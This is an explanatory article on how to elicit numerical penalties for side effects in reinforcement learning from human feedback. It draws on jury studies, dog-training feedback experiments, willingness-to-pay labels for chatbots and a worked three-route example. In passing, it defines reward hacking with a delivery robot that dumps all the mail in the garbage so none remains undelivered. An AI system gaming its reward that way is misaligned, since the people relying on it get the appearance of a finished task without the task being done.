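# Eliciting numerical penalties for side effects from human feedback in reinforcement learning

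## Side effects, rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, to act so that it collects as high a numerical score as possible. Its designers write the score, which usually measures one task. Damage the agent does while completing that task, such as soiling a carpet or splashing a pedestrian, does not lower its score unless the designers account for it. Researchers call such damage a side effect, or often a "negative side effect". One remedy is to ask people how bad each side effect is, turn the answer into a number called a penalty, and subtract the penalty from the score.

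*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and much-cited account of side effects. It describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but a room contains many such things, and nobody can be expected to list them all. The paper attributes the problem to rewards that cover only one aspect of a large environment and are implicitly indifferent to the rest, so that even a tiny gain on the task can lead the agent to cause a major disruption. The test suite *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a small box-pushing puzzle. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists side-effect avoidance among the forerunners of its own work on language-model agents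 that call software tools.

### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every time step before it gets out, so the fastest way out has the highest total reward.

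The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

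Because of that requirement, a penalty for side effects can depend only on distinctions that the state already makes. In one experiment in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) removed the type of floor surface from the state of a box-pushing agent. Whether a push did damage depended on the surface, and the agent became worse at avoiding the damage.

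The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it favours getting rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. If the task has a known, finite length, γ can be 1.

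Discounting makes a penalty count for less the later it occurs. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 10 on the tenth action counts for only about 6.3 at the start, although the owner of a rug presumably minds a late stain just as much as an early one. The worked example below therefore uses γ = 1, so that every step and every stain counts in full.

### What counts as a side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired, unmodelled effects of an agent's actions that occur alongside the intended ones. Their standard example is an agent that has to push a box from one location to another as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything the job requires, such as how the box moves and how long each push takes, but the designers overlooked a rug on the quickest route. The agent takes that route and dirties the rug.

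In the definition, "undesired" means that whether something counts as a side effect depends on a person's preferences. Amodei and colleagues remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. "Unmodelled" means that the fault lies in the description of the problem, not in the learning. An agent with unlimited data and a perfect learning algorithm would still cross the rug, and more training on the same reward would only make an agent cross it more reliably.

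Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar collect cases from ordinary products in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. They also describe a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed and drenches people beside the road. Driving that fast is the right choice if only travel time counts.

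A side effect in this sense differs from a failure at the task. In the rug example, the robot delivers the box to the right place on time. If it had got stuck halfway, the task reward would have reflected the problem. The overview allows for side effects that stop the agent from finishing, but notes that these are easier to identify and that much of the research concerns effects that don't prevent the agent from completing the task. It excludes system failures and harm from deliberate attacks on the system. Deliberate misuse falls outside the definition because someone who orders a robot to ruin a rug intends that effect, and asking that person for a penalty would not protect the rug.

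Reward hacking is a related problem in which the agent scores well without doing the job. The textbook section *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that puts all the mail in the garbage so that none remains undelivered. A robot that causes a side effect does deliver the mail, but does some other harm along the way, such as spilling coffee on the carpet.

Saisubramanian and colleagues further limit their own methods to side effects that appear immediately after an action, always follow from the same action in the same state, and are undesirable but not safety-critical. The last restriction seems important because, while it is sensible to weigh a dirty rug against a few minutes of a robot's time, few people would want an agent to weigh an injury that way. The overview recommends redesigning the system in safety-critical cases.

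### Avoidable and unavoidable side effects

A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, from first action to last. Each trajectory in a given environment has some probability of producing the side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues formally define a side effect as avoidable if at least one policy completes the task and brings that probability to zero on every trajectory it can produce. Otherwise the side effect is unavoidable, because every policy that completes the task has some chance of causing it.

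Whether an agent can avoid a side effect depends on both its task and its surroundings. It can avoid puddles if a dry road leads to its destination, but not if every road has puddles. It can't avoid getting dirt on the rug if the rug covers the entire floor. In *Social Impact*, the delivery robot can keep its coffee off the carpet, but may be unable to deliver outdoors without running over ants. A person can change whether a side effect is avoidable without modifying the agent, for example by rolling up the rug.

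By this definition, a side effect is avoidable whenever some policy does not cause it, however inefficient that policy is. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that the owner may prefer some dirt if the agent needs ten times as long to go around the rug. So the agent has to balance the task against the damage even when side effects are avoidable, and a rule such as "avoid whatever is avoidable" would often get that balance wrong. Where damage is unavoidable, the rule doesn't help the agent choose between a light stain and a heavy one.

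### The penalty function and the combined objective

A penalty function assigns a number to the damage done by side effects. In general, it covers a whole trajectory in a given environment and depends on how much the user tolerates. For learning, researchers usually need a simpler penalty, P(s, a), for each state-action pair, which is zero for harmless actions and larger for worse ones. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, each action takes one unit of time, and pushing the box carries a penalty of 10 (severe) over one type of surface and 5 (mild) over another.

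The simpler form can only represent total damage as a sum over single actions. Suppose the first scratch ruins a table's finish and the second hardly matters. The penalty is the same for both scratches unless the state records that the table is already scratched. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that their feedback method cannot handle damage that does not break down into a sum over single actions.

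Given a task reward R_T(s, a), which measures only how well the agent does its assigned job, the combined objective is

R(s, a) = R_T(s, a) − β · P(s, a).

The penalty weight β multiplies every penalty by the same factor, so it cannot change how a severe side effect compares with a mild one. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses two fixed weights in the objective, one on the task reward and one on the penalty function. Only their ratio affects behaviour, because multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant does not change the ranking of policies. Doubling every penalty and halving β also leaves behaviour unchanged.

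Subtracting a penalty for side effects from the task reward only makes sense if both are in the same unit. If the reward is measured in minutes and the damage in cleaning bills, somebody has to say how many minutes a clean rug is worth. This exchange rate is the amount of task performance a person would give up to avoid one side effect, and it depends on the task. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that knocking over a vase is acceptable when trying to save someone's life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the reward and the penalty separate in their method and give the task priority, partly because the units differ.

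### Three routes across a room

This example is invented, but its penalties match those in the box-pushing experiments. A robot has to carry a box across a room by one of three routes, and each step reduces its reward by 1. The room's owner considers one severe side effect exactly as bad as 10 steps and one mild side effect as bad as 5. The penalty weight is 1.

| Route | Steps | Side effect | True penalty | Total cost |
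|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | one severe | 10 | 20 |
| B | 14 | one mild | 5 | 19 |
| C | 22 | none | 0 | 22 |

A robot that counts only steps takes route A. When penalties for side effects are included, route B is best. Route B adds 4 steps but lowers the penalty by 5, because it replaces a severe side effect with a mild one. Route C adds another 8 steps to remove the remaining penalty of 5, so the owner would rather have the mild stain. Both side effects are avoidable because the robot could take route C, but the best policy still causes the mild one. If furniture blocked route C, some damage would be unavoidable and B would still be the right choice.

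The table also gives a way to measure mistakes. Regret is the gap between the policy the agent follows and the best available one, measured here by the owner's true costs. Taking route A has a regret of 1 and taking route C a regret of 3, so the overcautious robot does worse than the one that ignores side effects altogether.

### What a person can be asked

In practice, someone has to elicit numbers like the owner's 10 and 5 from a person before they can go in a table. There are three rather different questions one could ask.

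One kind of feedback indicates only whether an effect is bad. In the format that Anand and Saisubramanian call approval, the robot proposes an action in some state, and the person approves or disapproves. On the three routes, the owner would object to the damage on A and B but not to anything on C. A robot that treated every objection as a veto would therefore take C, which the owner considers the worst of the three.

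A person can also tell the robot which of two effects is worse. In the ranking format of the same study, the robot shows two possible actions in one state and the person picks the safer one. The robot then labels the chosen action acceptable and the other unacceptable, so a mild stain can be labeled acceptable only because the alternative was severe. Even a correctly recorded ranking doesn't determine which route is best. The ranking "severe is worse than mild, and mild is worse than nothing" fits penalties of 3 and 2, which make A the best route, as well as penalties of 30 and 20, which make C the best.

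The combined objective requires a measure of how bad a side effect is in units of task reward, such as "about ten steps' worth." A label like "severe" carries more information than a bare objection, but it still has to be converted into a number. Anand and Saisubramanian collect severity labels, and in their experiments they set the penalty at 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested asking for the number directly, with a person stating the exact penalty for randomly chosen pairs of state and action. They treat this as an ideal setting and add that expecting such answers is often unrealistic.

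## Why people find it hard to give an exact penalty

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested an agent that learns from exact penalties, a setting they consider unrealistic. The agent did significantly less damage after it received 500 answers about randomly chosen states and actions. The answers were penalties of 5 and 10 that the researchers had already written into the simulation, so no one had to come up with a number when the agent asked.

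In the box-pushing task, a state consists of the robot's position, the surface under it and whether it is pushing the box. The robot's owner would be asked 500 questions like this one: "The robot is in the third column and fifth row of a 15-by-15 grid, pushing the box over the rug, and it moves one square to the left. How bad is that, measured in the robot's time?"

There are at least five reasons to doubt that a person asked for an exact penalty could answer well. Some come from the paper, and others from research on juries and on training robots. The reasons are independent, so a good objection to one doesn't refute the others. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

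### The number is an exchange rate between unlike things

Most owners know they would wait a little longer to keep a rug clean, but not all day. An exact penalty requires them to know exactly how long they would wait, and few people have had a reason to work that out. A penalty of 10 steps, for example, means that the owner would accept a detour of 9 steps to save the rug but refuse one of 11.

One could reply that people trade unlike things all the time, using money as a common unit. They pay for taxis to save minutes and cleaners to save effort. Economists rely on this when they ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get something. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) cites hundreds of laboratory and field studies in support of the method. An owner who thinks cleaning the rug costs $30 and a minute of the robot's time is worth 50 cents has in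 effect stated a penalty of 60 minutes.

An owner can express a penalty in minutes by estimating what the side effect costs in money and dividing by the value of a minute. This works fairly well for damage that comes with a bill, but less well for a drenched pedestrian or a scratched heirloom, where there is no bill to look up. The calculation also combines two guesses, so their errors can multiply. If the owner puts cleaning at twice its real cost to her and a minute at half its real value, the penalty is four times too large.

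### People agree on order more than on scale

The most detailed evidence on this point comes from research on American juries. In some lawsuits, a jury can award punitive damages, which the defendant pays on top of compensation as a punishment and a deterrent. The jury has to turn its view of the defendant's conduct into a dollar amount, on a scale with no upper end.

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports an experiment on how people set punitive damages, and *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment less technically. The researchers paid 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, $35 each to take part. They wrote ten short descriptions of cases in which a customer was injured and sued a company, then produced 28 versions by varying the size of the company and, in four of the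 cases, the severity of the injury.

Each respondent judged ten cases, one version of each, and assumed that the company already owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the company deserved to be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The rest named a sum in dollars.

Average punishment ratings hardly differed between demographic groups. Across the 28 versions, the correlation between men's and women's average ratings was .97, and the median correlation across all pairs of demographic groups was .99. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Individuals within each group still disagreed with one another.

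To see how similar two juries' verdicts would be, the researchers drew 12 responses at random for each version and took the median as the verdict. They then drew 12 new responses per version and correlated the two sets of verdicts. They repeated this many times for each type of question, and also with juries of 30.

| What the simulated jurors gave | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
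|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 |
| Sum in dollars | .42 | .80 |

The dollar verdicts were erratic even though each was the median of 12 answers. In one version with a large company and a severe injury, the middle 95% of simulated jury verdicts ranged from $500,000 to $15 million.

Sunstein and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the psychology of measurement. When psychologists ask people to put numbers on the loudness of sounds, they usually first fix a reference, called a modulus, for example by calling one sound a 5. Without a modulus, everybody invents their own. If one listener calls a sound 200 and another calls it 10, and the first then gives a new sound 500, the second will probably give it about 25. The listeners agree on the ratio between the sounds even though their numbers are far apart. A dollar award for punishment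 is a judgment of this kind, with a meaningful zero, no upper limit and no modulus.

A penalty for a side effect has these features too, if the robot simply asks for a number. But a juror is expressing anger at a wrongdoer, and an owner has nobody to be angry with when a robot dirties a rug. A juror also spends someone else's money, while the owner gives up her own time to protect her own rug, which might make her answers more careful. The cases in the study concerned injuries, so it is a guess that people judge stains the same way.

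The largest difference is that a jury experiment pools many people's scales, while a household robot might need only one. Suppose the owner says 200 for a severe stain and 100 for a mild one. If her ratios are sound, the severe stain is twice as bad, and the only unknown is the penalty weight β, which converts her scale into steps. With β = 0.05, her answers become 10 and 5 steps. So the lack of a modulus leaves one unknown number instead of hundreds when the robot learns from a single person, and one per person when it learns from several.

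A reference can also reduce the disagreement. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues (1997) in which mock jurors set awards for pain and suffering. Telling them the average award for similar injuries, the usual range or a few examples made their awards much less variable. But the reference has to be close to the case being judged. Sunstein and colleagues suspect that jurors would still not know what to award if they knew only that $200 fits a reckless act with minimal harm. A penalty of 1 per step may be an equally poor guide to the penalty for ruining a rug.

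The main dispute about these findings concerns real awards. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (1997) found that objective features of a case predict the logarithm of its punitive award rather well, and concluded that critics had overstated how unpredictable awards are. Sunstein and colleagues accept the result but reply that companies pay the dollar amount, not its logarithm, so a company can face a modest loss or a disastrous one in identical cases. Their reply seems to apply to robots too, because the agent subtracts the penalty itself, and in the three-route example, halving or doubling both penalties changes the best route.

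Exxon paid for the jury experiment, and large companies like Exxon are the ones that pay such awards. According to the paper, Exxon bears no responsibility for the analysis.

Letting people discuss a penalty may not help them set it. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 people and found that a jury's dollar verdict was systematically higher than the median figure its members gave before discussion. A family that agreed on a penalty by discussing it might also set it too high.

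In the jury experiment, Sunstein and colleagues took the median dollar award of all respondents as the view of the community. Punishment ratings from 12 people correlated with this median at .77, compared with .69 for dollar awards from 12 people. Asking for a rating on a short scale and converting it to dollars with a formula fitted to a large sample was therefore a better way to estimate the community's award than asking for dollars. Severity labels for side effects rely on a similar conversion.

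### Tolerance differs between people and settings

A penalty depends on what the user tolerates, so the same stain can have different penalties in two households. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein (2021) surveyed people about this. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes how they recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to fill in a preliminary questionnaire. They invited 300 of them to take two further surveys, one about a robot vacuum cleaner and one about a self-driving car. Each of these two surveys produced 183 valid responses.

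The vacuum cleaner in the survey sprayed water on the wall while it cleaned the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, and braked harshly at stop signs. Respondents chose a low, medium or high level of tolerance. Their choices varied and depended on how severe the effect was. People would tolerate mild to moderate effects but wanted as little of them as possible.

Respondents were also generally willing to accept a less efficient machine, such as one that took a longer route. They were more positive about this for the car than for the vacuum cleaner. Saisubramanian suggests this is because human drivers also take detours around bad roads. If so, how much extra time people will accept to avoid damage depends partly on what they are used to, and a penalty someone gives for one machine may not be right for another.

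The survey is good evidence against a single penalty set at the factory, but weaker evidence that penalties are hard to state, because people who want different penalties may each be able to state their own. Respondents were also not asked for numbers, and two people who both chose "medium" may have meant different things by it. They had not lived with the machines they were judging, either.

Setting penalties takes more work because tolerance for side effects varies between households. A manufacturer can't just spend a year establishing the right penalties and ship them with the robot. Each household has to supply its own, and few owners will want to answer 500 questions before the robot can carry a box.

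### An action judged alone hides its consequences

Saisubramanian and colleagues note that people may find it difficult even to approve or disapprove of a single action, because one action doesn't convey the agent's overall behaviour. They did not test this claim. Giving the action a numerical penalty is presumably harder.

People can give the wrong penalty by judging the total damage when the robot is asking about a single action. In the box-pushing task, the penalty of 10 applies to every push over the delicate surface. Suppose the rug is five squares wide, and the robot asks the owner about one push in the middle of it. She imagines the dirty rug and says 10, meaning the whole mess. The robot records 10 for each of the five pushes and expects a total penalty of 50. Her answer was sensible for the whole rug, but to give the correct penalty per push, she would have to know how many pushes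 there will be and divide the damage among them.

Judging things one at a time may also make people's answers too similar. In the jury experiment, each respondent judged one case before seeing any others, then judged nine more. Sunstein and colleagues found that people who see a case on its own tend to place it near the middle of a bounded scale, so they distinguish too little between serious and trivial cases. They considered this effect far less important than the problem with dollars. Still, a robot that asks about random state-action pairs without offering a comparison creates the conditions for this effect.

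The methods of Saisubramanian and colleagues only cover side effects that appear immediately after an action, so the owner can see the damage without having to predict later effects. But whether it makes sense to cross the rug also depends on how long the way round is, which a snapshot of one push doesn't show. Strictly, the owner doesn't need to know this, since the agent can account for the detour itself if she scores only the damage. People probably don't separate the two so neatly, though, and someone who knows that there was no other way through may well call the same push less bad.

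### Numbers given during training are comments on behaviour

A person could also watch a robot work and score each action, but people seem to use these scores to teach. They may give an action a high score because it is better than the robot's earlier ones, in which case the score is a poor measure of how good the action is.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Participants on Mechanical Turk had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking over green squares, a task much like carrying a box past a rug. They learned beforehand whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer path than necessary. A good dog took the shortest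 path that avoided them.

After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "do nothing" in the middle. The dog did not learn, because the researchers had programmed it to behave in one of the three ways for two rounds and then always take the alright path in the third. The first step of the third round was therefore identical for everyone, and only the dog's history differed.

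| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score for the same step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised an action when it replaced something worse and punished it otherwise, so their feedback on the same action in the same state had no fixed value, and even its sign changed.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such scores follow a quantity called the advantage:

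A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then behaves as usual. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

The three routes across the room show how scoring by advantage distorts a penalty. Route A, which leaves a severe stain, has a total cost of 20, compared with 19 for route B and 22 for the clean but long route C. If the robot switches from C to A, the advantage is 22 − 20 = +2. If it switches from B to A, the advantage is 19 − 20 = −1. An owner who scores by advantage therefore rewards the severe stain in the first case and mildly punishes it in the second. A robot that read her scores as penalties would conclude from the first that she liked the stain, and from the second that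 it was only as bad as one extra step, when her true penalty is 10.

The formula also predicts that praise will fade, because once the robot always takes route B, choosing B again has an advantage of zero. Other researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, although MacGlashan and colleagues concede that fatigue may be the cause. An algorithm that treats each score as the value of an action can then go wrong. In a case study with a real robot, MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER, an earlier method that makes this assumption, could unlearn what it had learned.

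The advantage only approximates how people score behavior. A dog that had always taken the alright path and took it again was doing no better or worse than usual, so its step should have scored zero. Participants gave it −18.3 on average, perhaps because they were annoyed that two rounds of training had changed nothing. Scores also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20. The groups with an alright and a good history did not differ significantly from each other, so the results support the change of sign but not the exact size of the scores.

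MacGlashan and colleagues responded with COACH, an algorithm that makes the agent's latest action more or less likely in proportion to the score, rather than storing the score as a reward. They used it to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks and likewise treats feedback as a judgment of recent behaviour relative to what the trainer wants.

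In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed how COACH behaves when trainers score an action by its reward, its agreement with a desired policy, or its advantage. They found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with all three kinds of score, and proposed a variant that they prove converges for each. Trainers don't say which kind of score they are giving, so a method that works with several is useful. But a robot that learns a good policy from these scores still has no penalty it could reuse in another room.

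This finding may not carry over to questionnaires. The slider offered treats and electric shocks, which invited people to act as trainers. An owner rating a stain in a questionnaire has no robot to encourage, so her answer might not depend on the robot's earlier behavior. The finding is mainly evidence against collecting penalties from live feedback.

### The case for asking how much

Asking people only which of two things is worse avoids the need for unreliable numbers, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that it loses essential information. They write about language models such as chatbots, which developers often train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Such data is ordinal, meaning that it records an order. They want cardinal data, which also records how much better one answer is.

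One example compares two models on three questions. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one question, while the second has slightly better style and spelling in its answers to the other two. The second model wins on two of the three questions, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is clearly the better choice.

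There is a short proof that no algorithm can solve this problem with ordinal data alone. Suppose two models differ on only two questions, and each model is better on one of them. Suppose also that two developers agree on which answer to each question is better but disagree on which question matters more. The developers will make the same choices between answers, so any algorithm will pick the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

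The same problem arises with side effects. As in the example of the three routes, owners who rank the stains identically can still need different routes, because one owner would let the robot spend far more time to keep the rug clean than another would.

Instead of asking people for an exact number, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much better one answer is from how often people choose it. This assumes that people choose the better answer more often when the difference is large. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies would be nearly the same even though the stakes are much higher for the medical advice. They add that most datasets contain only one choice for any pair of answers, so there is no frequency to measure.

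One study collected cardinal data by hiring five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers, to say how much they would pay to get the better of two answers. They made more than 25,000 judgments, and reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. One judgment was 6.34 for a proper list of data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message, and another was 0.13 for a somewhat more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

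The amounts carried real information. In one experiment, the researchers built pairs of models that differed on only three questions, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. A training method that used the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a standard method that used only choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the method that used amounts was right 92% of the time and the standard method was right 33% of the time.

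Results from training a full language model were more mixed. The model trained on amounts produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the model trained on choices. It did about four points better when the researchers gave more weight to the answers people would pay more for, and worse where the difference was a matter of style. This pattern is roughly what one would hope for from a method meant to put important things first, but the improvement isn't large.

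One weakness is that nobody actually paid anything, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research which found that stated and paid amounts did not differ much. Another is that labellers disagreed a good deal. On a small set of questions that several labellers answered, Whitfill and Slocum report a "congruence" of about 67% between them.

In the jury experiment, sums of money were the least reliable answers. These results conflict with that finding less than they seem to, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This puts someone who thinks in tens of dollars on the same scale as someone who thinks in cents. It removes the personal modulus and keeps the ratios, which people seem to be good at judging.

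Dividing the amounts is harmless for a chatbot whose entire reward comes from the labels, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behavior is best. It causes a problem for a robot whose task reward already has a unit. Dividing the owner's penalties by a personal constant preserves how stains compare with each other but loses how any of them compares with a step. The question therefore has to mention the robot's time directly, or the penalty weight has to come from another source.

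The proof covers only choices between two answers to the same question, so it does not show that rankings are never enough. An owner who chooses between a fast route that leaves a stain and a slow route that doesn't is also only ranking two options, but her choice gives some information about how much delay she would accept to avoid a stain. Whitfill and Slocum relied on such choices in their experiment when they asked labellers which model they preferred overall. A robot can therefore learn about the strength of a preference without asking for a number, as long as its questions ask people to weigh time against damage.

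### Ratings of whole runs

Another option is to have people rate complete runs of the robot on a short scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents one such method, R4. This avoids the problem of judging actions in isolation, because the person sees everything the robot did.

R4 takes one run from each rating class, predicts the total reward of each run and ranks the runs by that prediction. It then adjusts its reward function until the ranks match the ratings. Suppose a person rated three runs 1, 2 and 0, and R4 ranked them 0, 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, which average about 0.67, and R4 adjusts the reward function to reduce that average.

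R4 uses only the order of the classes, so it does not assume that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good". An earlier method by White and colleagues (2024) sets numerical boundaries between the classes and pulls the predicted totals towards the middle of each class. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this method can rule out the person's true reward function, whereas R4 keeps exactly the reward functions that fit the order. Their proof assumes that people rate without mistakes.

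In another test of R4, eight participants gave 100 ratings each in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. They could choose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12, another sign that people use different scales. They rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Despite the differences between raters, R4 learned faster and reached higher scores than the earlier method. The sample was small, and participants judged how well the simulated robots moved, not what the robots damaged.

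Applied to the three routes, such ratings would narrow down the penalties without fixing them. Suppose the owner rates route B good, A neutral and C bad, taking both time and stains into account. Let s be the penalty for the severe stain and m the penalty for the mild one, both in steps. Her ratings mean that

14 + m < 10 + s < 22,

so s is less than 12 and exceeds m by more than 4. The true values of 10 and 5 satisfy this, but so do 11 and 1. Any pair that fits makes route B the best in this room. In a room with other distances, two such pairs could recommend different routes.

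Past behaviour influences ratings too. Kharyal and colleagues expect people to adjust their standards as the robot improves, much as the dog trainers did. In their tests with simulated feedback, they therefore divided poor runs into finer classes early in training and merged those classes later.

None of the studies described here asked people to state a numerical penalty for a side effect. The closest are the dog experiment, which collected scores for steps on a path around forbidden squares, and the willingness-to-pay data, in which people put amounts on the quality of chatbot answers. The claim that exact penalties are unrealistic to expect is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from related problems. Researchers could easily test it directly by asking owners how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a particular stain, asking again a month later, and then checking whether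 the owners preferred the route their answers implied.

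## How an error in the penalty changes the best policy

An error in a stated penalty does no harm if the robot still chooses the same policy, which it does over a range of penalties. At the edge of that range, a tiny further error makes a different policy best, and the robot's behaviour changes abruptly.

### Why there is a threshold

Suppose there is only one kind of side effect, with penalty p. Let T(π) be the expected task reward of policy π and N(π) the expected number of side effects it causes. With a penalty weight of 1, the combined objective is

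V(π) = T(π) − p · N(π).

T and N depend on what the robot does, not on the penalty, so the value of each policy plotted against p is a straight line. The line starts at T and falls by N for every unit of p. The same reasoning works for several kinds of side effect because, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, a policy's return is a linear function of the rewards.

Now compare a fast policy with a careful one that earns less task reward and causes fewer side effects. The fast policy is better as long as

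p < (T_fast − T_careful) / (N_fast − N_careful).

The right-hand side is the task reward the robot has to give up for each side effect it avoids. If the robot could choose only between route A (10 steps and a severe stain) and route C (22 steps and no stain), the right-hand side would be 12 steps. The robot would take A with a penalty of 0 or 11.9, and C with a penalty of 12.1 or 500. For this choice, it only needs to learn whether the owner's penalty is above or below 12.

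With more than two policies, the best policy at each penalty is the one whose line is highest there. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes this for problems with several objectives, where a weight on each objective corresponds to the penalty. The highest lines form a convex curve of straight pieces, each belonging to one policy. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable value from any state is piecewise linear in the weights.

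The curve has corners but no jumps, because two policies are equally good where their lines cross. The agent's behaviour changes abruptly at each corner. Some lines are never the highest. For example, if route B took 17 steps instead of 14, multiplying both penalties by the same factor would never make it the best route.

### The thresholds on the three routes

The owner's true penalties are 10 for the severe stain on route A and 5 for the mild stain on route B. If the robot multiplies both by a factor c, the routes appear to cost:

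- A: 10 + 10c
- B: 14 + 5c
- C: 22

A and B tie when 10 + 10c = 14 + 5c, which gives c = 0.8. B and C tie when 14 + 5c = 22, which gives c = 1.6.

| Factor c | Route the robot takes | Regret by the owner's true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | A | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | B | 0 |
| Above 1.6 | C | 3 |

The penalties can be 20% too low or 60% too high without changing the best policy. Beyond either limit, the loss does not grow with the size of the error. For example, a robot whose penalties are 21% too low (c = 0.79) loses exactly as much as one that ignores stains.

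Next, suppose the mild penalty is right and only the severe one, s, is wrong. Route A appears to reduce the robot's total reward by 10 + s, while B reduces it by 19 and C by 22. The robot takes A if s is below 9 and B if it is above 9. Understating the severe penalty by a little over 10% therefore changes the route. Overstating it by any amount never makes the robot take C, because s does not affect the choice between B and C.

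An error in the mild penalty, m, has a less intuitive effect. If only m is wrong, route A totals 20, B appears to total 14 + m, and C totals 22. B is best while m is below 6, but above 6 the robot switches to A. An owner who sets m to 7 instead of 5, to be on the safe side, ends up with the severe stain, because the higher penalty makes the only route with a mild stain look worse than the route with a severe one.

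If both penalties may be wrong at once, route B is best whenever m is less than both s − 4 and 8. These conditions define a region in the plane of possible penalties. Oh and Kim (2012) treat reward functions in general the same way in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, dividing the space of possible rewards into convex regions, each with its own best policy.

Because of convexity, the owner can check a range of penalties by testing only its extremes. Suppose she is sure only that the penalty for the severe stain is between 10 and 14 steps and the penalty for the mild one is between 4 and 5.5. Route B is best at all four combinations of the extremes, so it is best everywhere in between, and she doesn't need to be more precise.

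### How wide the safe range is

The range of penalties that leaves the best policy unchanged can extend much further on one side of the estimate than on the other. *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) derives exact thresholds and applies them to a shop deciding when to restock. The shop has an estimated fixed cost of $40 per order and an estimated penalty of $100 for each item a customer has to wait for. This penalty is a bit like one for a side effect, because no bill shows what an annoyed customer costs the shop.

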